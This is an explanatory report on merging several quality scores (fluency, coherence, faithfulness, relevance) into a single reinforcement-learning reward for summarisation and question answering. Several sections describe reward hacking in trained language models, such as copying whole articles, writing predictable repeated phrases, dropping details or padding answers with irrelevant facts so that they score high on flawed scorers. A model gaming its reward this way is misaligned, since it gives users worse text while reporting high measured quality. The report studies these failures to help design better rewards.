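# Combining fluency, coherence, faithfulness and other quality scores into one reward for reinforcement learning

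## What a combined reward is and where it enters training

A combined reward is a single number that a developer computes from several quality scores of the same text. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes texts, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number, and the training algorithm makes texts with high numbers more probable. The algorithm needs one number per text, but quality has several aspects that do not always improve together. For example, a summary can read smoothly but misstate its source, or get every fact right but be hard to follow.

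In this report, an aspect is one separately defined quality of a text, such as fluency. A scorer is the program, trained model or AI judge that rates a text on one aspect. A text's score profile is the list of its ratings, and the aggregation rule (or scalarisation) is the formula that turns this profile into the combined reward. The policy is the language model being trained. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible texts, and training moves probability from some texts to others.

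### The four usual aspects

Much summarisation research works with four aspects, in the wording of Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, who had crowd workers and experts rate the output of 16 summarisation systems on 100 news articles. Raters gave each summary a mark from 1 to 5 on each aspect:

- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences. Fragments, bad grammar and formatting faults lower it.
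- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together. A coherent summary builds from one sentence to the next and is more than a heap of related facts.
- Faithfulness, under the name "consistency" in SummEval, is factual agreement with the source. Every statement has to follow from the source document, so an added detail counts against the summary even if it happens to be true.
- Relevance is the choice of important content. Raters took marks off for redundancy and excess detail.

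Papers name and define these quality scores differently. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) uses "faithfulness" and accepts whatever a reader can reasonably infer from the input. A judge prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) has "accuracy" and "coverage", and counts freedom from English errors as part of coherence, so fluency has no separate score. The prompt in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) follows the SummEval definitions nearly word for word but tells the judge to ignore capitalisation, which SummEval treated as a fluency fault. Two rewards with the same labels may therefore reinforce somewhat different things.

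The expert ratings in *SummEval* show that a system can score much higher on one aspect than on another. NEUSUM, which copies selected sentences from the article, averaged 4.98 on faithfulness but only 3.22 on coherence. GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers did not train for the task, scored higher on coherence (3.63) but far lower on faithfulness (3.40). Copied text can still be coherent. The article's first three sentences, copied unchanged, scored 4.16 on coherence, presumably because a journalist had written them to follow one another.

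### Where the scores come from

The simplest scorers are rules, such as a length limit, a format check or a count of shared words. The best-known rule in summarisation is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary.

Trained metrics are models built to rate text. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong et al., 2022) introduces UniEval, which gives a question-answering model a question such as "Is this a coherent summary?" and turns the answer into a score. The same model scores all four aspects.

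A reward model learns from human choices instead of definitions. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give that response the higher score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formulation, in which the probability that annotators prefer text 1 to text 2 is σ(r1 − r2). Here r1 and r2 are the model's scores for the two texts, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Such a model often returns one overall score, but a developer can still use it as one scorer among several.

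AI judges are general-purpose language models with written instructions. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*, showed GPT-3 four rated examples and read its rating of a fifth text from the reply. Rating fluency and coherence required only the summary, while rating faithfulness also required the source. The rank correlation with human ratings on the SummEval data ranged from 0.37 for fluency to 0.49 for faithfulness, similar to UniEval's. Later judges agree with human raters more closely. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That is good agreement for an evaluation tool, but the judge and a human rater would still rank many summaries in a different order.

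### From a score profile to one number

The most common aggregation rule is the weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Here r1 to rK are the scores on K aspects, and the weights w1 to wK set how much each score counts. If every weight is 1/K, the sum is the average. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes summing or averaging raw scores as the default, but notes that equal weights do not guarantee equal influence.

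A term can also lower the reward. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summariser for the memory of AI agents. A second model uses the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of the agent's history, and an AI judge rates the reconstruction on precision (how much of it the real history supports) and recall (how much of the real history it recovers). The reward adds the two and subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length. Without the penalty, the summariser might earn the highest reward by keeping nearly everything.

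From here on, this report uses three invented summaries of one article as a test case, each scored from 0 to 1 on fluency, coherence and faithfulness.

| Summary | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| B: polished but partly invented | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.817 |
| C: copied from the source | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.767 |

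The plain average ranks summary B above summary A. B scores 0.30 lower on faithfulness but 0.18 higher on fluency and 0.17 higher on coherence, so its average is about 0.017 higher. Compensation is when a high score on one aspect makes up for a low score on another. Any weighted sum allows it, including a sum over a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward on easier ones.

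### One training step

Feng and colleagues describe training a model on the average of the four aspects. At each step, the policy writes eight summaries of each of eight Reddit posts, 64 in all. The judge, a frozen copy of the untrained model, rates every summary from 1 to 5 on relevance, faithfulness, fluency and coherence, with a separate query for each aspect. The reward is the mean of the four ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A completion with no usable summary gets 0.

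From this point on, the calculation no longer uses the individual scores. A summary rated 5 for fluency, 5 for coherence, 4 for relevance and 2 for faithfulness has a mean of 4 and a reward of 0.75. A summary rated 4 on all four has the same mean and reward, so the rest of the training step treats the two alike.

The next quantity is the advantage, which expresses how much better a text did than the texts it competes with. Feng and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the competitors are the other texts for the same prompt:

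advantage of text i = (Ri − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If A, B and C formed a group, the mean reward would be 0.794 and the standard deviation 0.021. The advantages would come to about +0.27 for A, +1.07 for B and −1.34 for C. (Dividing by so small a standard deviation stretches small gaps, a matter for the section on scales.)

The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters to make texts with a positive advantage more probable and texts with a negative advantage less probable. Standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In the example, the update therefore makes all of B more probable, including its invented statements, and makes C less probable, even though C is the only summary without a factual error. Each update changes the policy only slightly, and training repeats the process with new texts from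 the updated policy.

GRPO dates from 2024. The older standard, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from a half-finished text. The advantage of a token then depends on how the outcome compares with that estimate. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory and computation. Shen and colleagues present GRPO as a way to avoid this extra memory and computation by using the group's mean in place of the critic's estimate. The difference matters little for the combined reward, because both methods take one number per text. Both also cap the size of an update. They track the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the incentive to move it further disappears.

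A second brake is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It charges the policy for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. For a text y written in answer to a prompt x, the PPO version is

reward after penalty = R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability of the text under the current policy, πref(y|x) its probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. In GRPO the penalty is usually a separate term in the training objective; Feng and colleagues set β to 0.05. Shen and colleagues call it the standard bound on reward hacking, meaning a rise in the measured reward while the quality behind it stalls or falls. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, on the grounds that long training has to take the policy far from its starting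 point anyway. With or without it, nothing in the penalty depends on the aspects. A drift towards invented facts costs as much as an equally large drift away from them.

Three of the four models in the runs by Feng and colleagues got worse at summarizing news. After 100 steps, a separate judge rated the trained models' summaries, again averaging the four aspects. The average, out of 100, fell from 83.8 to 30.9 for one model, from 78.3 to 40.8 for a second and from 95.6 to 81.8 for a third, while the fourth stayed level at about 89. The researchers link the damage to the judges used in training. When judging their own output, the two models with the largest losses often failed to prefer human-written summaries to their own or to return a readable score at all. Averaging was not to blame, because all four aspects dropped together in the three models that got worse, and no other way of combining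 such unreliable scores could have repaired them.

### A short history

Combining quality scores into one reward predates today's chatbots. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for simplicity, 0.25 for relevance (keeping the original sentence's meaning) and 0.5 for fluency, measured by the sentence's probability under a language model. The researchers tuned the weights on one dataset and kept them for two others. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used word overlap, a version of it that favours important words, and entailment, the probability that the summary's sentences follow from the reference summary. They thought it was too awkward to scale and weight these rewards correctly in a sum, so they trained on one reward in one small batch of examples and on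 another in the next. They also had to correct the entailment score for length, since very short sentences scored misleadingly well. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, used a weighted sum of scores for question answering, word overlap, fluency and length, and searched a grid of candidate weights on development data.

Some papers used other formulas. *Keep it Simple* (2021) multiplied its scores, and Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding only the lowest of the four UniEval scores. Weighted sums became common again with GRPO. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a topic score with a length score. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) adds ROUGE and length to BERTScore, a measure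 of similarity in meaning, because BERTScore alone tended to reduce word overlap. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the fixed aspects with a rubric, a checklist of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge marks the criteria one by one. Scorers have changed a great deal since 2017, from word counts to judges that read the source, but their scores are still usually added together.

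## Why an average that works for evaluation can fail as a reward

An evaluation uses the average to measure the quality of existing texts, which the evaluator picked before seeing any scores. Training uses the same average at every step to determine which texts the policy will write more often. The policy therefore drifts towards whatever scores highest, including texts that score highly by mistake.

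### Searching for high scores also finds the scorer's errors

Suppose a scorer's rating of a text equals the text's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors average zero. The average rating of 1,000 fixed texts will typically be off by about 0.003 (0.1 divided by the square root of 1,000), because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. That is accurate enough to compare two systems whose true averages differ by 0.02.

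If a policy writes 16 texts for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will on average be about 0.25 above the mean. This is because the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.141 (the square root of 0.1² + 0.1²), and the highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so about 0.125 of the difference is better quality and 0.125 is scorer error. That error is roughly forty times the scorer's error of 0.003 in the evaluation. If the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the chosen text's rating would be 0.39 above average but its quality only 0.08 above.

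The same reasoning applies to GRPO, although it reinforces every above-average text instead of keeping only the best one. In the first example, error on average accounts for half of any text's lead.

Evaluation also involves some selection when a developer tries 16 versions of a system and reports the one with the best average. But if each average has an error of 0.003, luck would add less than 0.006 to the winner's score.

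The example is also mild in that its errors are random, so the policy can learn nothing from them, and quality still rises. Real scorers have errors that depend on features of the text. If a judge overrates confident wording, the policy can learn to write confidently, and the error then recurs in every text. Averaging over 1,000 texts would not remove such an error from an evaluation either, although it would cancel out when comparing two systems that write equally confidently.

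### A reward has to fix a rate of exchange

Readers of an evaluation can ignore the average if they have the separate scores. For *Reference and Document Aware Semantic Evaluation Methods for Korean Language Summarization* (2020), six judges rated 200 news summaries from 1 to 5 on three aspects. The paper defines an average of the three but also reports each one, with 3.8 for relevance, 3.6 for faithfulness and 3.9 for fluency. A reader who cares mainly about facts can see that faithfulness scored lowest.

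Evaluations reported as a single number can also mislead, because very different score profiles can have the same average. An overall metric may not even track the individual aspects. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), ROUGE correlated only minimally with human ratings of each of the four aspects when all systems were pooled. However, an evaluator can rescore the texts, whereas in training the policy has already changed by the time anyone notices the problem.

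Training also cannot leave the trade-off to the reader. The three summaries from the previous section show how much depends on it. Give faithfulness a weight w and split the rest equally between fluency and coherence. Below a w of about 0.37, the polished but partly invented summary B comes first. Between 0.37 and 0.43, the balanced summary A does, and above 0.43 the copied summary C takes over. Moving one weight from 0.35 to 0.45 is enough to produce all three winners. Equal weights are a rate of exchange too: they let a gain of 0.1 in fluency cancel a loss of 0.1 in faithfulness. (The effective rate also depends on how widely each aspect's scores vary, which the section on scales explains.)

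*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows one way to choose the rate deliberately. The paper trained AI agents that search for information before answering a question. The reward was the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, with both scores running from 0 to 1. The search bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can still reverse smaller differences. An answer that scores 0.60 after a perfect search earns 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.80 after a search that found nothing.

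To choose the coefficient, the researchers applied several candidates to saved runs, using 768 groups of five from early in training and 128 groups from later stages. They counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers and how often it flipped the sign of an advantage. Any developer with saved score profiles can easily repeat this check. However, it only shows how a coefficient affects the outputs of past policies, and a policy trained on the new reward may write quite different ones. Including runs from later stages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

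*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term misweighting for a reward that includes the right aims but gets their relative importance wrong. In one example, a traffic system's true objective combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions. The researchers trained agents on several kinds of flawed reward, measured their performance on the true one, and looked for sudden changes in behaviour as the agents became more capable. A wrong weight may look harmless with a weak policy but cause trouble with a stronger one.

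### Aspects that rise together can separate

The choice of weights matters little when the aspects agree, but it becomes the main factor in which texts rank highest when they conflict. For example, two aspects with equal spread could be combined with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or with 0.8 and 0.2. If the correlation between the aspects is 0.9, the two combined scores have a correlation of 0.99, so an evaluator could use either. If the aspects correlate at 0.5, the combined scores still correlate at 0.94. That correlation drops to 0.69 when the aspects correlate at −0.5, and to 0.36 when they correlate at −0.9.

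Quality scores that rise together in an evaluation will probably start to conflict during training. The outputs in an evaluation usually come from systems of very different ability, and a better system tends to do better on every aspect. As a policy improves, it uses up the changes that help all aspects at once. The limit is the Pareto front, the set of score profiles in which a text can gain on one aspect only by losing on another. With two aspects, if two profiles on the front differ, one has the higher score on the first aspect and the lower score on the second, however closely the aspects agreed among the original systems.

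Human ratings suggest that quality aspects agree only modestly even before any training. *WIDAR* (2022) reports Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between human ratings of summaries on four aspects. Tau was 0.53 between coherence and relevance, 0.38 between faithfulness and fluency, and 0.23 to 0.27 for the other four pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.25 means that two aspects put about five out of eight pairs of texts in the same order, where chance would give four. The paper attributes the closer link between coherence and relevance to redundancy, since repetition hurts both. A faithfulness rating is a weak predictor of relevance, and the choice of weights can already affect how an evaluator ranks individual summaries.

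When a text is good in some aspects and poor in others, an AI judge can hide the difference by letting its score for one aspect influence its scores for the rest. Li and Chaturvedi tested for this in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. They took texts with the same human score on one aspect and divided them into two halves, one where the other aspects were at a similar level and one where they were not. A judge that lets a summary's smoothness affect its relevance score should do worse on the second half. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, the correlation with human ratings on the SummEval data was on average 0.20 lower in that half, and the gap was statistically significant for all four aspects. Judges are therefore less reliable on texts of uneven quality, which are the texts for which the weights matter most, and their scores will become less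 reliable if the policy moves towards such texts.

### What happens to an aspect that the reward measures badly

Economists have studied a similar problem in human work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone for several tasks when some are harder to measure than others. One example is a teacher paid according to pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss higher-order thinking, so the teacher may put less effort into teaching it.

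In their model, the worker divides effort between tasks at a personal cost and dislikes risk. The employer sees noisy measurements of the work and pays a fixed wage plus a commission proportional to what the measurements show. If the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best commission on task 1 is

α1 = (B1 − B2 · C12/C22) / (1 + r · σ1² · (C11 − C12²/C22))

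B1 and B2 are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C11 and C22 are how quickly the marginal cost of effort on each task rises with effort on that task, and C12 is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ1² is the noise in the measurement.

Suppose the measurement is perfect, so the denominator equals 1, and suppose B1 and B2 are both 1 and C12/C22 is 0.6. The best commission is then 0.4, even though task 1 is worth 1 to the employer, because a higher commission would pull too much effort away from task 2. If the tasks help each other instead, with C12/C22 at −0.6, the best commission is 1.6.

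Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. Suppose that the burden on the worker depends only on total effort and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. The best linear contract then pays no commission, even if the worker is indifferent to risk, because any positive commission would move all the effort to the measured task. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus.

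*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this idea to AI, suggesting that it may be better to weaken the incentive on a measurable task than to harm performance on a task that the reward cannot capture. An accurate fluency metric does no harm in an evaluation report that lists every score, but combining it with a poor faithfulness scorer in a reward can make the summaries worse.

The model fits text generation when aspects compete, for example when a summary has a strict word limit and explanatory links between sentences take space from facts. It fits less well in other ways, because a policy has no aversion to effort or risk and does not read the contract and plan its work. Training makes high-scoring texts more probable. The nearest equivalent of the fixed wage is to leave an aspect out of the reward and rely on the policy's existing ability. This is a weaker safeguard than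 a teacher's own motivation, since only the KL penalty, if there is one, discourages the policy from losing that ability. Developers also have to find out which aspects compete. *SummEval* showed that even copying from the source does not always reduce coherence.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers any optimiser whose objective covers only some of the attributes people care about. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. In one example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at 0,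 for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly.

The researchers prove two general results. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its minimum. Under two conditions, optimisation also eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first condition is, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

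These theorems apply most directly to a reward that leaves out an aspect, such as one that scores fluency, coherence and relevance but not faithfulness. They are also relevant to a faithfulness scorer that checks only names and numbers, because it leaves out false claims about causes. They do not cover a reward that measures every aspect accurately but weights them badly. Rating scales also have a minimum, so the loss in measured quality cannot grow without limit. The theorems assume that the optimiser reaches the maximum of its objective, but a training run with a KL penalty and a limited number of steps may stop while true quality is still rising.

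Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant while the others improve. A KL penalty is at best a crude substitute for this, because it discourages all changes alike. The second is to revise the objective regularly. They prove that this can guarantee improvement up to a point if the changes between revisions are small and the optimiser lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so improves the others.

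In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the 1991 model to AI and make the broader claim that reward hacking is structural, not a correctable bug. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality. It gives a measured dimension the weight λ·r + (1 − λ)·w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)·w, where r is the dimension's weight in the reward, w is its true importance and λ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour. They prove that an unmeasured dimension never gets more effort than the designer would want, and usually gets less.

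The proof assumes that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, which is doubtful for text. A policy that learns to keep track of who did what in an article could improve faithfulness, coherence and relevance together. The proof is therefore a good reason to look for neglected aspects, but it does not show that every training run will harm them. Some runs do, such as the rubric training described in a later section, where coverage rose while appropriateness fell.

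### Can one number express several aims?

A more basic objection is that no single number could get the trade-off right, however carefully a developer chose the aspects and weights. This objection conflicts with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence itself can arise from maximising reward. This is a different and bolder claim than the reward hypothesis, and only the hypothesis matters for a combined reward. The paper covers the hypothesis briefly, noting that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

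Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that statement but argue that weighted sums cannot reach every good compromise. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of summary. One scores 0.90 on fluency and 0.30 on faithfulness, another scores 0.30 and 0.90, and a balanced one scores 0.55 on both. With equal weights, either lopsided summary gets 0.60 and the balanced one gets 0.55. With any other weights, one of the lopsided summaries scores even higher. No weighted sum selects the balanced summary, although neither of the others beats it on both aspects. To get balanced summaries, the developer needs a different formula. A policy could write each lopsided kind half the time and average 0.60 on both aspects, but no reader would get a balanced summary.

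The second example is a strict priority, in which fluency matters only between texts that are equally faithful. If scores can take any value in a range, no way of combining them into a single number preserves that order. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, five times the faithfulness rating plus the fluency rating does preserve it, because one point of faithfulness then outweighs the largest possible difference in fluency.

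They also argue that a system that learns from the whole list of scores can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the combined number has to learn again. In a shorter account of the argument, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that learning from the whole list usually needs more computation. They also explain that thresholds can delay the reward. If an agent has to reach a minimum on one objective while maximising another, the designer must often wait until the end of the task to compute the reward. This delay matters for a robot that acts over many steps, but much less for a summary, which usually gets its score at the end anyway.

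A reader commenting on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argues that a system that computes several values and then combines them with a formula is still maximising a single, more complicated objective. The commenter sees two advantages in keeping the values separate: people can inspect them, and they can change the formula while the system is running. A developer who trains on a combined reward can get the first advantage just by saving the individual scores for each output.

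Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replaced the general dispute with exact conditions. Four of them come from the classical theory of rational choice. For any texts X, Y and Z, or random mixtures of texts:

- Completeness: the developer can say which of two is better, or that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
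- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same share of Z does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A utility function can represent any preferences that meet all four conditions. It gives each text one number and ranks policies by the expected value of that number. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition for rewards that depend only on the latest step of a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that such rewards cannot express some tasks. A reward for a finished text can depend on the whole text, so the first four conditions are the important ones here.

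Ordinary goals for a summariser can violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options equally with a third should not change which of the two is preferred. Suppose a developer wants the most fluent policy whose average faithfulness is at least 0.80. Text X scores 0.60 on fluency and 0.80 on faithfulness, while Y scores 0.90 and 0.70. Only X meets the requirement, so a policy that always writes X is better than one that always writes Y. Now let each policy write text Z, which scores 0.50 and 0.95, half the time. Both policies then meet the requirement, and the one with Y is better because it is more fluent (0.70 against 0.55). No fixed reward per text can reproduce this reversal. A reward can, however, express a minimum for each individual text by giving zero to any summary that scores below 0.80 on faithfulness.

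Completeness is harder to check. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out incomparable goals. A developer may have no view on whether a slightly clearer summary is worth a small risk of error, but the reward will still imply an answer.

For most text generation, then, averaging the scores is a bigger problem than using a single number. When its conditions hold, the theory guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that this function is the average. A developer who would reject any summary with invented statements has consistent preferences that a single number can express, but the plain average still ranks summary B first.

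## Choose the aspects and their scorers

An aggregation rule can only combine the scores it receives, so the choice of aspects and scorers comes before the choice of formula. The following procedure helps with both:

1. Take one scorer and work out what text would get its highest score if nothing else counted. The answer depends on how the scorer works, whatever the name of the aspect.
2. If that text is bad, add an aspect on which it would score low.
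3. Ask the same question about all the scorers together, and repeat until the highest-scoring text is a good one.

The third step matters because all the chosen aspects can miss the same problem. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave UniEval entire news articles as summaries of themselves. The articles averaged 0.920 across UniEval's four scores, compared with 0.864 for human-written summaries. Fluency hardly changed and the other three scores went up. Even relevance rose, from 0.781 to 0.869, although SummEval's definition of relevance penalizes excess detail. A policy could therefore earn a high average by copying the whole article, unless a length limit prevented it.

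### Fluency and predictable text

Many developers measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each word of the text. For a text of n words, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(word i | earlier words) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely words. Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, turned this into a reward between 0 and 1:

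fluency reward = exp(−PPL/σ)

The constant σ determines which differences in perplexity noticeably change the score. Summaries in their setting had an average perplexity of about 3,000, and they got the best results with σ = 1,000. A summary with a perplexity of 3,000 then scores 0.05, and one with a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.37. With σ = 1, both would score practically zero, and the policy couldn't learn from the difference.

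This reward is highest for the text that the language model predicts best, which need not make sense. He and colleagues took the ten most frequent four-word sequences from a set of Wikipedia articles and joined them in random order. The result had a perplexity of 4.5 under GPT-2, compared with 25.6 for real paragraphs. In *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), perplexity also fell as texts contained more repeated words.

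A large σ reduces the incentive to write such text. At σ = 1,000, the random phrases would score 0.996 and the real paragraphs 0.975, a small difference that another aspect could easily outweigh. At σ = 20, they would score 0.80 and 0.28.

Two kinds of aspect can penalise predictable text. One counts repetition directly. In the random phrases, 54% of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 2% in the real paragraphs. The other compares the text with its source. He and colleagues tried the same trick on summarisation and translation metrics, and it did not work, probably because random phrases match neither the source nor a reference text.

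Hyun and colleagues took the second route, adding the fluency reward to a score for similarity in meaning to the source and a score for closeness to a target length. The policy did not collapse into stock phrases. On 100 test sentences, annotators judged its summaries more fluent than an earlier system's in 32 cases and less fluent in 10, with the rest tied. The fluency reward also seems to have helped, since ROUGE-1 for eight-word summaries fell from 29.1 to 27.3 without it. However, the earlier system had the higher fluency score (0.914 against 0.886), contrary to the annotators' judgments.

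A developer should also avoid scoring fluency with a language model closely related to the policy, because it may favor the policy's text. The smallest GPT-2 gave better perplexities to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself than to text from larger versions, while a model from another family ranked the larger versions' text higher.

### Faithfulness and short or copied text

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text follows from another. As a faithfulness scorer, it should give top scores to a sentence copied from the source, or to a statement so vague that it can hardly be wrong. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested how far a policy would move toward such summaries in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary, combined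 with a KL penalty, and it included no score for relevance, coherence or length.

When an 11-billion-parameter model wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, most of the feared damage did not appear. The classifier accepted 95% of the summaries, up from 64%. A measure of the average length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, compared with around 5 for models on a news dataset whose summaries are mostly copied excerpts. Summaries became about 18% shorter, but human raters liked them better. Raters found that 78% contained the important information, up from 62%, and that 61% were concise, up from 35%.

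The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did collapse under the same settings, writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones. Roit and colleagues suggest that a large reference model gives uninformative or copied summaries a low probability, so the KL penalty discourages them. If so, the penalty made up for a missing aspect in the reward, but only when the model was good enough.

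Even the larger model learned to omit details. The researchers examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training, nearly always for the better. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as what the police had arrested someone for, and in 13 it had made a detail more general. That may be harmless in a one-sentence summary, but a long report could lose much of its content this way. The aspect to add is completeness, or relevance with a scorer that penalizes missing content.

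*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) shows how such aspects counterbalance each other. The researchers trained a policy to answer questions from given passages, using separate reward models for relevance (which also covered repetition and incoherence), factual errors and completeness. They then repeated the training without one of the reward models. Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but the share of answer passages free of relevance errors halved. Without the factual model, answers became 23% shorter and more relevant, but less accurate and less complete.

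An opposing aspect cannot correct a scorer's mistakes, though. In the experiment by Roit and colleagues, the classifier accepted 95% of the summaries, but human raters found only 57% fully supported by the article. Most errors were small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. A completeness scorer would not catch these additions, so the developer needs a stricter faithfulness scorer.

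### Factual precision and irrelevant facts

Precision is the share of a text's claims that are correct. A model can get perfect precision with a single safe fact, which is much easier than writing fifty correct ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long answers to factual questions with this problem in mind:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats the reference answer, otherwise 0)

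T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a checking program can support with web searches. The first term is therefore precision, and the second rewards detail. The third comes from an AI judge that compares the answer's relevance and general quality with those of an answer from the untrained model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The relevance weight μ was 0.1 whenever the reward included the relevance term.

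| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

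Chen and colleagues warn that training on precision leads to short answers, but it did not in this comparison, where the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One possible reason is the extra 1 in the denominator, which they added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten correct claims score 0.91 and 48 correct claims out of 50 score 0.94.

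The answers became less relevant, and the detail term made this worse. When the researchers rewarded precision and detail together, both improved, but the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the policy added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on precision and detail, but a relevance score can penalize it.

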